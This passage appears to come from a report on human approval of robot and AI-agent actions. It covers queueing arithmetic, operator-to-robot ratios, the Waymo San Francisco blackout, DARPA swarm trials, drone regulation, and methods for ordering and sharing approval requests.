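Under time pressure, people use less of the available information or consider it less deeply, according to research that Olson reviews. They also tend to stick to one strategy, and their performance falls. For an operator with a growing queue, shorter reviews have an immediate benefit because they clear the queue faster.

Suppose an operator with no routine work supervises ten factory robots. Together the robots send 60 requests an hour, and the operator spends an average of 40 seconds on each. The company then doubles the number of robots to 20. At 40 seconds per review, the queue would grow without limit, so the operator cuts the average to 20 seconds. Suppose one request in ten is bad, and a 40-second review catches 90% of the bad ones but a 20-second review catches only 40%.

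| Robots | Review time | Operator's busy time | Mean time to an answer | Bad proposals approved per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 s | 67% | 120 s | 0.6 |
| 20 | 40 s | more than 100% needed | grows without limit | – |
| 20 | 20 s | 67% | 60 s | 7.2 |

When the team doubles in size, the operator approves 12 times as many bad proposals. A manager who watched only the queue would miss this, because the larger team gets its answers twice as fast as the smaller one and the operator is no busier.

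The approval budget can also hide the problem. A designer who timed reviews in the team of 20 would measure 20 seconds and calculate a limit of 30 robots, or 21 at 70% utilisation. The team would appear to be within this limit only because the operator had stopped checking properly. Review time is therefore of little use for setting a limit unless the designer also measures how many bad proposals the reviews catch.

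The share of requests that the operator approves is weak evidence of how well the operator catches bad proposals. If the operator never rejects a good proposal, the approval rate in this example rises from 91% to 96%, but it would also rise if the robots' proposals improved. An experimenter can reliably tell the difference by including some proposals known to be bad and counting how many the operator rejects, much as Olson and Sarter put a conflict into every descent.

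Operators can also empty the queue by turning approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage involving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. In 80 of them, the user had approved all actions in advance, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, some of which were among those 80, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research on Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, which found that more experienced users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. In effect, these users have moved from management by consent to management by exception, in which the agent acts unless the user stops it.

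In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. According to a summary by the software vendor Hyrax, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these data to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. Users' own impressions are more favourable. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully.

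The 97% figure should not be applied to robots. Most of those prompts concern a single command within a task the user has already chosen, while a robot's request to change goals is about whether to take on a different task. The agent's plans are a closer match, and Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of those. Rescue operators might also be more careful than developers, because a developer can often undo a bad edit but nobody can recover an hour in which a robot failed to search a room. The decline over a session is more likely to apply to robots, because 20 factory robots would send 50 requests in 25 minutes.

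## Operator-to-robot ratios in swarms, drone fleets and robotaxis

Most of the laboratory experiments put one person in charge of fewer than 20 machines. Field ratios are often much higher. In a US military trial, one person commanded about 100 robots, and Waymo has about 43 cars for every remote assistant on duty. Neither figure measures how many approval requests a person could answer, and Waymo's staff have already fallen behind once.

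### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city. Traffic lights went dark along major roads. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The company designs them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns.

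Many cars crossed this way without trouble. Others stopped at or in the middle of intersections, some with hazard lights blinking, and drivers had to swerve around them. One resident said five Waymos were crowding a single intersection, Fortune reported. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that some cars were blocking emergency vehicles and called Waymo's chief executive to ask the company to remove them. Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

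Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the cellular links between the cars and the remote staff. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gave a different explanation. The cars can handle dark traffic signals themselves, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm their choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. A backlog formed, and some answers came late, which added to the existing congestion.

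Waymo did not publish the number of requests or how long the cars waited, but a rough calculation suggests that the timing of the requests mattered more than their total. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a confirmation and each had taken 10 seconds, the work would have taken about 19 hours, or 17 minutes for each of the 70 people Waymo reported on duty two months later. At a minute per request, it would have taken each person 100 minutes, which the staff could probably have managed if the requests had been spread over several hours. But signals in the same district fail together, so many cars send requests at once, as in the earlier example of 30 robots after an aftershock. The calculation leaves out cars that never got across and requests from other cities.

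The waiting cars may also have caused further requests. In the machine-repair model, a stopped robot sends no new requests, but a car stopped in a traffic lane can block the cars behind it, which may then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which Smith pointed out is difficult for a company that treats each car as independent.

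### What the critics said

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, called the episode an "operational management failure". He saw no sign of a software fault in the cars. He thought Waymo could not handle so many robotaxis needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. An earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

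Missy Cummings, who led many of the drone experiments described earlier, told Axios that the problem should have been obvious, since California loses power all the time.

Smith speculated that the way Waymo sorted and assigned requests might be partly at fault. Smith had seen weak systems for this elsewhere in the industry and thought they could cause spiralling delays, worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. Delays also spiral in the queueing examples with expired and duplicate requests, but nobody outside Waymo knows whether either happened in San Francisco.

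Smith also asked what a car does while it waits. On the standard scale of driving automation, a level 4 vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith wrote that level 3 is arguably a better description of a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. In this report's terms, the cars that stopped in intersections had sent blocking requests, and other road users bore much of the burden.

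Some companies have planned for slow answers. Aurora told Senator Markey that its trucks must stay safe even if no remote specialist responds, for example by pulling off the freeway. Zoox, another robotaxi company, wrote that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of available robotaxis if necessary. Koopman wanted Waymo to do something similar, though a company would have to act before the cars got stuck.

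### Manoeuvres and goals

During the San Francisco blackout, the cars asked remote staff to confirm manoeuvres that would have let them continue to their existing destinations. None of the requests was for a change of goal, so the blackout does not directly test goal approval.

It is still the best field evidence of how an approval queue can back up when many robots ask at once for the same reason. Confirmations should also take less time than goal reviews, so if confirmations can cause a backlog, goal reviews could cause one with fewer robots.

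Waymo itself made the largest goal change of the day when it directed its whole fleet to pull over and park, without waiting for each car to propose it. It then brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy was to send every car more information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce requests during outages, when they would otherwise surge, but it also lets the software make decisions that people used to check. Waymo did not say how often a confirmation had prevented a mistake, so outsiders can't judge how much safety the change gives up.

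### Stoppages in 2026

Waymo's cars have stopped in groups since then, though not always because they needed an answer from a remote assistant. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that some ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. The holiday crowds were a shared cause, but remote assistants could not recharge the cars. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reported that several cars stalled in November when heavy rain flooded the city's streets, in places three feet deep.

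A recall the same month is more closely related to the blackout. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo updated its software because the cars had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic. California had already barred the cars from its freeways after several incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. During the blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some intersections. Even a car with information about the power cut would need help there if it misinterpreted the officer's signals.

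By August 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars kept meeting situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Removing one cause of requests therefore doesn't rule out a surge from another.

### How many people answer Waymo's cars

Waymo published its staffing figures in February 2026, after Senator Markey asked for them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Each week, the cars drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

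These figures give about 43 cars per assistant, but no assistant supervises a fixed group of cars. Waymo wrote in its letter to the senator that assistants don't watch cars continuously. When a car sends a request, the system matches it with a free assistant with the right certification, who returns to the pool after handling it. About half the staff work in the United States and half in the Philippines. Only a US team handles the most complex events, such as collisions.

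Requests wait far less often when assistants share a queue. Suppose requests arrive at random and each assistant is busy 70% of the time. If each assistant served a separate group of cars, 70% of requests would wait, compared with only about one in 300 if all 70 assistants shared one queue and could answer any request. In practice, fewer assistants can answer a given request because they hold different certifications. Sharing also helps little when a large part of the fleet asks at once.

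If 70 people cover 3,000 vehicles, they can't be driving them all remotely, since 70 people could drive at most 70 cars at once. The ratio is much weaker evidence about how often the cars ask questions. A commentary published by Human Progress nevertheless argues from it that the software must be handling the vast majority of driving situations alone.

At 70% utilisation, 70 assistants could answer 17,640 requests an hour if each took 10 seconds. Waymo's cars together drive an average of about 24,000 miles each hour, so the staff could keep up with a request every 1.3 miles, or seven per ride. If each request took a minute, they could keep up with one every eight miles. These are upper limits. The true rate may be far lower, and it can't be worked out from the staffing figures.

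Waymo says it measures remote assistants on correctness as well as handling time, but a prompt answer can still be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The car was supposed to be able to reject bad advice but did not do so in this case.

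### One commander and 100 robots

The highest ratios come from OFFSET, a programme by the US defence research agency DARPA to develop swarms for use in cities. In November 2021, teams brought their swarms to a mock town at the Fort Campbell army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Adams, Hamell and Walker measured the workload of the people commanding one of the swarms. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system at the same exercise, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

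Adams and colleagues studied a swarm of small ground robots and several types of drone. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 physical vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way. The commander sat in a building with no view of the vehicles and saw a model of the town through a virtual reality headset. Coded tags on walls and boxes represented enemies, explosives, civilians and intelligence. A typical mission was to gather intelligence, use it to find a particular target, and secure the target.

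The commander mostly made decisions about groups. An engineer on the project told Popular Science that the operator dealt with the swarm "as a collective, not as individuals" (*An inside look at how one person can control a swarm*). The team wrote a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started each phase when conditions seemed right. The commander could also issue new tasks, such as surveying the outside of a building, and either name the vehicles or let the software choose suitable ones nearby. Vehicles planned their own routes. If they blocked one another, the commander normally gave them time to get clear, then nudged them or sent them somewhere else.

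The vehicles could change some of their goals without permission. A ground robot disabled by a simulated enemy drove to a medic if the swarm had found one. A disabled drone flew back to the launch area and landed. Drones with low batteries could hand their tasks to others. The commander learned of many of these changes afterwards and spent some of the busiest minutes working out which vehicles were still active.

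An approval rule would have made this ratio impossible at the rates used for the factory. If 100 robots each sent six requests an hour and each review took 40 seconds, the reviews would take 6.7 hours of work every hour. A commander who spent 70% of the time on reviews and had no other duties could answer 63 requests an hour, or one from each robot every 95 minutes.

### How the researchers estimated workload

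Adams and colleagues divided workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. The commander wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks converted 30-second stretches of these readings into workload estimates, and the researchers combined the components into a score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. They classified scores of 60 or more as overload.

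The score reached that threshold in eight of the 12 recorded shifts. Of 12,181 estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range. The average score was about 47, and the commanders completed their missions. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy a mixed swarm of 100 robots in the real world.

More than a third of the overload estimates came from one shift on 16 November, when important visitors were watching. The team wanted to put all 91 physical vehicles to work at once and keep as many as possible moving. During the 35-minute demonstration, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range. The commander was trying to clear blocked vehicles sooner than usual and issue new tasks as the swarm lost vehicles. The share fell to about 5% after the visitors left, but that period included the longest continuous overload. It lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander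 tried to work out how many vehicles were active or disabled and how many drones needed new batteries.

An approval request arriving during those minutes would probably have waited. The commander could postpone much of the work because the vehicles continued their tasks or returned by themselves. If they had needed to stop until each request was approved, they would have stood still when the commander was least able to answer.

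The workload scores are rough. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from an earlier model, even though the job was mostly visual. They did the same for speech workload in several shifts. The noise meter failed during every shift, and they replaced the missing readings with random values based on the good ones. They had trained the networks on a different job, a laboratory simulation of supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.

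On the visitors' day, the estimated physical workload sometimes reached the overload range, although the commander was not moving enough to explain it. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which change heart rate and breathing. The commander's own ratings during the demonstration were generally lower than the estimates. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3%.

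Only two people served as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years and used the interface several hours a week. Other team members changed batteries, watched for hazards and revived disabled drones by walking through the launch area with a transmitter. The trial is good evidence that an expert can direct about 100 robots by giving orders to groups. It doesn't show what an ordinary operator could do. It also doesn't show how workload changes with swarm size, because the missions, weather and equipment changed from shift to shift.

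### Civil drones and the one-pilot rule

In the US, Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) rules for small drones, allows a pilot to fly only one at a time unless the agency grants a waiver. The FAA has funded research on multi-aircraft control through ASSURE, an alliance of universities, including a project on the skills pilots would need. Adams argues in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that delivery drones make business sense at scale, but that this will depend on a single person taking responsibility for them.

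There is also evidence for caution. McGuire and Monarrez (2021), in *Effectiveness of Human-Autonomy Teams in UAV Operations*, tested operators of the ScanEagle, a military surveillance drone, at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The operators managed four simulated aircraft through engine failures, uncontrolled climbs and other emergencies. Five of the six violated airspace limits when they had more than one aircraft, and some missed or misdiagnosed errors. The operators reported difficulty handling two or more errors at once and a tendency to get tunnel vision while dealing with one.

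McGuire and Monarrez concluded that ScanEagle operators were not yet ready to control several aircraft, although they accept that one person can control up to 12 drones when autonomy is higher. The study had only six operators and its emergencies were designed to overlap, so it can't establish a general limit. It does show why results of 100 robots and one drone per operator need not conflict. The OFFSET commander could leave a disabled robot unattended, while a person had to decide quickly where each failing ScanEagle should go.

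The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create a framework for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight and move away from assigning a pilot to each drone. A company's operations supervisor would be responsible for its flights, and flight coordinators would oversee them. The agency published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from publication, until 7 December 2026, to issue a final rule. Four days before the deadline, the final rule was still under the White House review that began on 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

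Much of the remaining dispute is about collisions. The proposal would require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, and the FAA reopened public comments on this requirement in January. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The number of drones one coordinator can oversee will also depend on how often the drones meet other traffic and whether their software can resolve the conflicts alone.

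### Approval under German law

Germany's road traffic law includes a form of management by consent. A 2021 amendment allows driverless vehicles in approved areas under a "technical supervisor", who must be a person. If a vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must put itself in a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge the situation. The supervisor then decides whether to approve the manoeuvre.

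This is closer to an approval rule than most remote assistance is, because the vehicle makes a specific proposal and waits for consent. But the proposal is about how to continue the journey, not where to go.

Two American companies describe similar arrangements in their letters to Senator Markey. May Mobility's remote staff can approve driving choices that would take the vehicle outside its usual permitted behaviour. A Motional vehicle that meets an unusual obstruction stops and sends a description of the situation and a plan, which the remote agent may approve or replace. Both companies leave the final check to the vehicle, which can reject an approved manoeuvre that has become unsafe. This guards against some approvals that are out of date because the road has changed since the request, but it doesn't help a vehicle that is still waiting for an answer.

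Tesla's remote staff can also change a car's destination. When they do, they choose the new goal themselves, so there is no proposal from the car to review.

### Why the ratios are not comparable

The published figures describe different jobs.

| Setting | Robots per person | What the person did | What the ratio leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET swarm (Adams and colleagues) | About 100, some simulated | Started mission phases and gave tasks to groups | Staff who changed batteries, revived drones and watched for hazards |
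| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Answered questions from any car in a shared queue | How many of the cars were on the road |
| Simulated ScanEagles (McGuire and Monarrez) | 4, with frequent violations | Handled emergencies on individual aircraft | Flights without emergencies |
| US small-drone rule | 1 without a waiver | Piloted the aircraft | Differences in autonomy between drones |

Chinese regulators long required roughly one remote safety operator for every three driverless vehicles, according to Human Progress, which attributes the rule to worries about traffic safety and taxi drivers' jobs. They have since loosened it. The gap between that ratio and Waymo's 43 reflects regulation as well as any difference in software.

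Even for identical jobs, the ratio alone is not enough to tell how busy an operator is. Suppose two companies each have 40 vehicles per operator. In the first fleet, each vehicle sends one request an hour that takes 10 seconds to answer, so the operator is busy 11% of the time. In the second, each vehicle sends two requests an hour that take 40 seconds each, so the operator is busy 89% of the time and long queues would form on an ordinary day.

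The ratio can also vary widely for the same machine. Based on the times in *Reverse to Advance*, one operator at 70% utilisation could supervise 82 robot arms doing the disk task but only 22 doing the test-tube task. A company that quoted 82 as its general ratio would overstate the number of arms an operator could supervise on the test-tube task almost fourfold.

Comparing two fleets requires at least their request rates and review times. A buyer or regulator would also want the request rate during the worst hour, because Waymo's average workload did not predict its workload during the blackout. The harm from a late answer matters too, because a robot that can wait safely for ten minutes allows a much higher ratio than a car stopped in an intersection, even if both send the same number of requests. An error rate would show whether short reviews are hasty.

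The companies already collect much of this data. Motional, for example, measures how long its staff take to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request. When the senator asked for operator-to-vehicle ratios, Waymo withheld them as confidential business information, though anyone can calculate the crude ratio from its published totals.

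## Ways to raise the number of robots one operator can approve for

Reducing the time spent on approvals raises the limit most when robots need little routine attention. The factory operator can supervise six robots if each needs routine attention and also sends six requests an hour, each taking 40 seconds to review. Halving the number of requests or the review time would raise that limit only to seven. Eliminating approvals would raise it to ten, because the routine work would remain. If the robots needed no routine attention, halving either quantity would double the limit from 15 to 30.

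### Asking less often

A designer can cut requests by requiring the software to be more certain of a new goal before proposing it, but the robots will then overlook some goals worth pursuing. In the earlier example, each robot passes 60 warm objects an hour, one of them a person. Suppose the robots no longer recognise every person. With a low certainty threshold, each robot sends requests for 95% of the people and 10% of the other objects, or nearly seven requests an hour. With a high threshold, it sends requests for 85% and 5%, or nearly four an hour.

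If the operator does nothing but 40-second reviews and always recognises a person, the better threshold depends on team size. Ten robots find 9.5 people an hour with the low threshold and 8.5 with the high one. Twenty robots with the low threshold send 137 requests an hour, but the operator can answer only 90, so the team finds about 12.5 people an hour. With the high threshold, the operator can answer every request and the team finds 17.

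A robot can also look again before it asks. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several AI agents that share one person's attention. An agent that lacks some information can search existing records, ask the person, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If the records contain the information with probability *p*, and one search finds it with probability *α* when it is there, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is:

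*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

With *p* at 0.6 and *α* at 0.5, the chance falls from 30% on the first search to 21% on the second and 14% on the third. How long the agent should keep searching depends on how bad it is to interrupt the person. In one example, an agent with no other work should ask at once if an interruption is up to 1.5 times as bad as one period of delay, but search three times first if it is 8 times as bad.

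A search robot that detects a warm wall could view it from another side before sending the operator a request. The second look avoids a request only if the heat comes from something harmless, such as a pipe, because the approval rule requires the robot to ask about a person anyway. Most warm objects are harmless, so this could still prevent many requests, but the robot stops mapping while it takes the second look.

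Asking more questions is sometimes better. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can keep searching after it asks a question and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. This option lowered the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but it made asking sooner worthwhile, which raised the chance that the person had to answer, from 50% to 75%. Withdrawal would also let robots remove proposals that were out of date.

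Merging requests saves the most time when one event affects many robots. If an aftershock makes 30 robots stop and request approval at once, reviewing each request separately keeps them waiting an average of 10 minutes 20 seconds. Software that detected the common cause could show the operator a single question, such as whether every robot should leave the east wing. If that review took two minutes, the fleet would save a total of 250 robot-minutes of waiting.

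Some robots may not belong in the group. If three of the 30 faced a different problem and each wasted 20 minutes on the wrong answer, the fleet would lose 60 of the 250 minutes it had saved, so merging would still save 190 minutes. But if one of the three was beside a survivor, the delay would outweigh the time saved. The operator might never notice the difference, because a question worded for the whole group leaves out details specific to one robot.

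Merging also concentrates mistakes. An operator who gets one answer in ten wrong makes about three mistakes in 30 separate reviews, but a single question for the whole group has a one-in-ten chance of sending all 30 robots the wrong way. A display could reduce both risks by listing the robots that fit the group least well, so that the operator can review them separately. Reviewing three robots separately would add two minutes.

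Designers can also let the software handle the easy cases, as Waymo did when it gave its cars more information about power cuts. A pilot who tried an early version of *FleetScape*, the mixed-reality table for supervising drones, wanted it to report only the complex errors. With either approach, the operator doesn't see the cases that the software misclassifies as easy.

### Shortening reviews without weakening them

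A better display can help the operator regain context faster and leave as much time as before for judging the proposal.

*FleetScape* shows the operator a three-dimensional model of the site, with the drones, their planned paths and the unfinished surfaces in one view. In early prototypes, selecting a drone made the model centre on it, zoom in, rotate and follow it. Pilots reached the drone faster but lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers switched to a gentler zoom. An operator approving a goal change needs to see both the robot and the rest of the mission, because the change may affect other robots.

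In the final study, pilots' scores for awareness of mission progress fell from 0.76 with five drones to 0.70 with fifteen, much less than their scores for awareness of individual drones. The display may have helped pilots follow the mission as a whole, but the study did not compare it with an ordinary one, so it can't show that the display shortened any interaction.

*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* tested a series of improved displays with five experienced operators who monitored the health of simulated drones. Marking abnormal readings and showing all the drones at once cut the time to check one drone from 5 minutes to 2. Operators took an average of 13 minutes to find the source of a fault before the display included a graph of each reading's history, and less than 5 minutes in 95% of cases afterward. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since the same operators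 used every version.

Operators managed 15 to 17 drones without the graph but only 10 with it, because with it they spent more of their time tracing faults. A display that makes thorough checks easier can lead people to make more of them, which may improve safety but doesn't raise the number of robots they can supervise.

Other aids save time while the work gets worse. In *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), six pairs of video-game players shared three or five simulated drones. The players had to find armed vehicles, confirm each one with a second drone's camera, and attack it. One set of aids showed which drone had the best line of sight, linked cameras and kept the picture at a constant scale. In the city area, these aids cut the average attack time from 64.5 seconds to 32.2.

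But over the whole experiment, players correctly attacked only 32% of the armed vehicles with these aids, compared with 56% under manual control. A second set of aids let them delegate a whole task, such as watching a building or patrolling a road. With this set, players were about as fast in the city, at 33.1 seconds, and attacked 60% of the armed vehicles. They rated both sets equally useful, at 6.75 out of 7, so the first set's lower attack rate was not apparent from either the timings or the ratings.

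Faster approvals could also let more bad proposals through. Two displays might each cut the average review from 40 seconds to 25, which would raise the factory limit from six robots to seven. Suppose one request in ten is bad. If the first display only speeds up understanding and operators still catch 90% of bad proposals, they approve about 0.4 bad proposals an hour. If the second saves time partly because operators skip checks, and they catch only 60%, they approve about 1.7. A designer can tell the displays apart by planting bad proposals among the requests and counting how many operators catch.

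### Answering in a better order

Reordering the queue can get answers sooner to the robots that need them most, but the operator stays just as busy because the number of requests and the time spent on each don't change. With 12 factory robots and no routine work, the operator is busy 80% of the time and robots wait an average of 200 seconds for an answer. If a fifth of the requests are urgent and the operator always takes those first, the average wait falls to 78 seconds for urgent requests and rises to 230 seconds for the others.

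Priorities also protect urgent requests during an overload. With 16 robots, more requests arrive than the operator can answer, but urgent ones still take only about 91 seconds. The rest pile up, which is acceptable only if those robots can safely wait or drop their proposals. The urgent label must also be used selectively. If half the requests in the 12-robot team were labeled urgent, the urgent ones would take 93 seconds and the others 307.

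When reviews differ in length, a standard rule is to divide the points lost per minute of delay by the review time and start with the request that has the highest result. Suppose one request loses 6 points for every minute until its review ends and takes 3 minutes to review, while another loses 3 points a minute and takes 30 seconds. Reviewing the more urgent one first loses 28.5 points in total. The rule puts the shorter one first, which loses 22.5. Deadlines complicate the rule, because a proposal that will expire before the operator can finish reviewing it should not be in the queue.

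Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance*, developed a method that also takes account of what each robot might do next. They treat the choice as a restless bandit, a problem of dividing limited attention among processes that keep changing whether or not they receive it. Their example is a fleet of delivery robots that pass through a series of waypoints and sometimes get stuck. Calculating the best plan for the whole fleet is practical only for a few robots, so the method scores each robot separately:

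1. List the states the robot can be in, meaning each waypoint combined with "working" or "stuck".
2. Imagine that the robot can buy an operator's help at each time step for a charge *λ*, and find the cheapest policy.
3. Vary *λ* to find the charge at which having help and going without cost the same in a given state. This is the state's Whittle index, and it measures how much help is worth there.
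4. While the fleet is running, look up the index for each robot's current state. If there are *M* operators, send them to the *M* robots with the highest positive indices.

The comparison in the third step uses the expected cost of each choice:

*Q*(*x*, *h*) = *C*(*x*, *h*) + *λh* + *γ* × (expected cost from the next state onwards)

Here *x* is the robot's state, *h* is 1 with help and 0 without, *C* is the cost of the current step, and *γ* is a number just below 1 that gives later costs less weight. The index is the *λ* for which *Q*(*x*, 1) = *Q*(*x*, 0). The method requires that raising the charge never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. Between 940 and 999 of 1,000 randomly generated problems met this condition, depending on *γ*.

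Dahiya and colleagues compared the index method with the best possible plan in simulated fleets of up to four robots and two operators. Its relative cost stayed within 1.13 of the optimum, although the gap grew as the number of robots per operator rose. In larger fleets, it did better than three simpler rules. The worst of these helped only robots that were already stuck, whereas the index method can send an operator to a working robot that is likely to get stuck soon.

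To apply the method to approvals, a designer would treat a robot waiting for an answer as a stuck one and would have to estimate how much harm each delay would do. The method assumes that robots don't affect one another, but one robot's goal change often affects others. It also ignores the time an operator needs to switch between robots. Good results in simulation may not carry over to people, since in Crandall and Cummings's experiment a computer-recommended order lengthened interactions and did not improve scores.

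Wang and colleagues show that no score calculated separately for each task can always give the best order. In their example, task A is urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the answer itself. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. Task C is the least urgent, and only the person can answer its question.

| Questions waiting | Expected cost if the person answers A first | Expected cost if the person answers B first |
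|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

If only requests A and B are waiting, the operator should answer A first. If request C is also waiting, the operator should answer B while A's agent searches, because the search will probably succeed and leave the operator free to answer C. A and B are the same in both cases, so fixed scores for them could not produce both orders.

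Their alternative adds a price for sharing the person. Let *V*ᵢ be the lowest expected cost of task *i* if it had a person to itself, and *V*ᵢⱼ the lowest expected cost of tasks *i* and *j* if they shared one. The price for that pair is:

*Δ*ᵢⱼ = *V*ᵢⱼ − *V*ᵢ − *V*ⱼ

The method estimates the total penalty for a set of tasks by adding the penalty for each task alone to the extra penalty for each pair that needs the same person. It then chooses the action with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future penalties. For example, suppose two agents have nothing left to do but wait for the person, who is available half the time. If their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period, the person helps the agent with the larger penalty first. The other waits two extra periods on average, so the pair adds a penalty of 2.

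In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's average cost was 0.07% above the optimum and 18% to 31% below the averages for three common rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with AI agents doing purchasing tasks. But the model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and take one period each, so it can't show whether a better order would lead a busy operator to review less carefully.

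### Sharing requests among operators

A second operator doubles the time available for reviews, and sharing one queue shortens the mean time to an answer. Suppose two operators each have their own robots, are busy 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8) and take an average of 40 seconds per review (*s* = 40). With separate queues, the mean time to an answer is *s*/(1 − ρ) = 40/(1 − 0.8) = 200 seconds. With a shared queue, it falls to *s*/(1 − ρ²) = 40/(1 − 0.64) = 111 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while a request waits.

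That figure assumes either operator can review any robot's request equally fast. An operator who doesn't know the robot needs extra time to learn its situation, which also makes both operators busier.

| Average extra time per review | Operators' busy time | Mean time to an answer, shared queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 80% | 111 s |
| 2 s | 84% | 143 s |
| 4 s | 88% | 195 s |
| 6 s | 92% | 299 s |
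| 10 s | 100% | grows without limit |

Just over 4 extra seconds per review cancel the whole benefit. If half the requests reach an operator who already knows the robot, each of the others can take about 8 seconds longer before the benefit is gone, which is very little time to find out what a robot has been doing. It is safer for operators to keep their own robots and take each other's requests only when they have none of their own. They would then do most of the extra learning when they would otherwise be idle.

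In experiments, real teams also gain less than the simple arithmetic predicts. Whetten and colleagues had 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs, directing simulated robots that searched for bombs. Half of them also directed robots that cleared mines. In the bombs-only task, pairs found an average of 7.1 bombs and lone operators found 5. In the combined task, pairs found 30.5 mines and lone operators found 28. The number of buildings limited how many bomb-searching robots were useful, and mines became harder to find once the easy ones were gone.

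The second person did reduce the workload. In the combined task, each member of a pair answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than a lone operator did, and reported 27% less time pressure. Pairs also found more mines when one member ran most of the mine-clearing robots (a correlation of 0.89). Specialising this way could reduce the learning time in an approval team, but each specialist would have a separate queue.

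In a simulation by Whetten and colleagues, an operator with time for ten robots achieved the best total performance with about five, because extra attention made each robot work better. Two operators with five robots each therefore outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for communication. The result depends on the assumption that extra attention improves a robot's work. An operator can't improve a robot that is working well and has nothing to ask, although spare time would shorten waits and help the operator handle a surge of requests.

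*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* compared teams and lone operators who used the same number of drones to watch a building. With three drones, a team of three missed 1% of the vehicles leaving the building, and a lone operator missed 3%. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25% of cases, against 8% for the lone operator, and took 13 minutes to settle into the job, while the lone operator took 3.5. The comparison is rough because the lone operators had extra software tools and the groups were small. The researchers concluded that a lone operator does better when the drones' views overlap, and a team does better when they don't.

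Duplicate reports suggest that approvers could also duplicate each other's work. A shared queue can keep two people from answering the same request, but they could still send two robots to the same survivor by approving separate requests. In the bomb search, team members could give a robot opposing orders, and it followed the last one. Each approver needs to see what the others have just approved, which adds to the work of reviewing each request.

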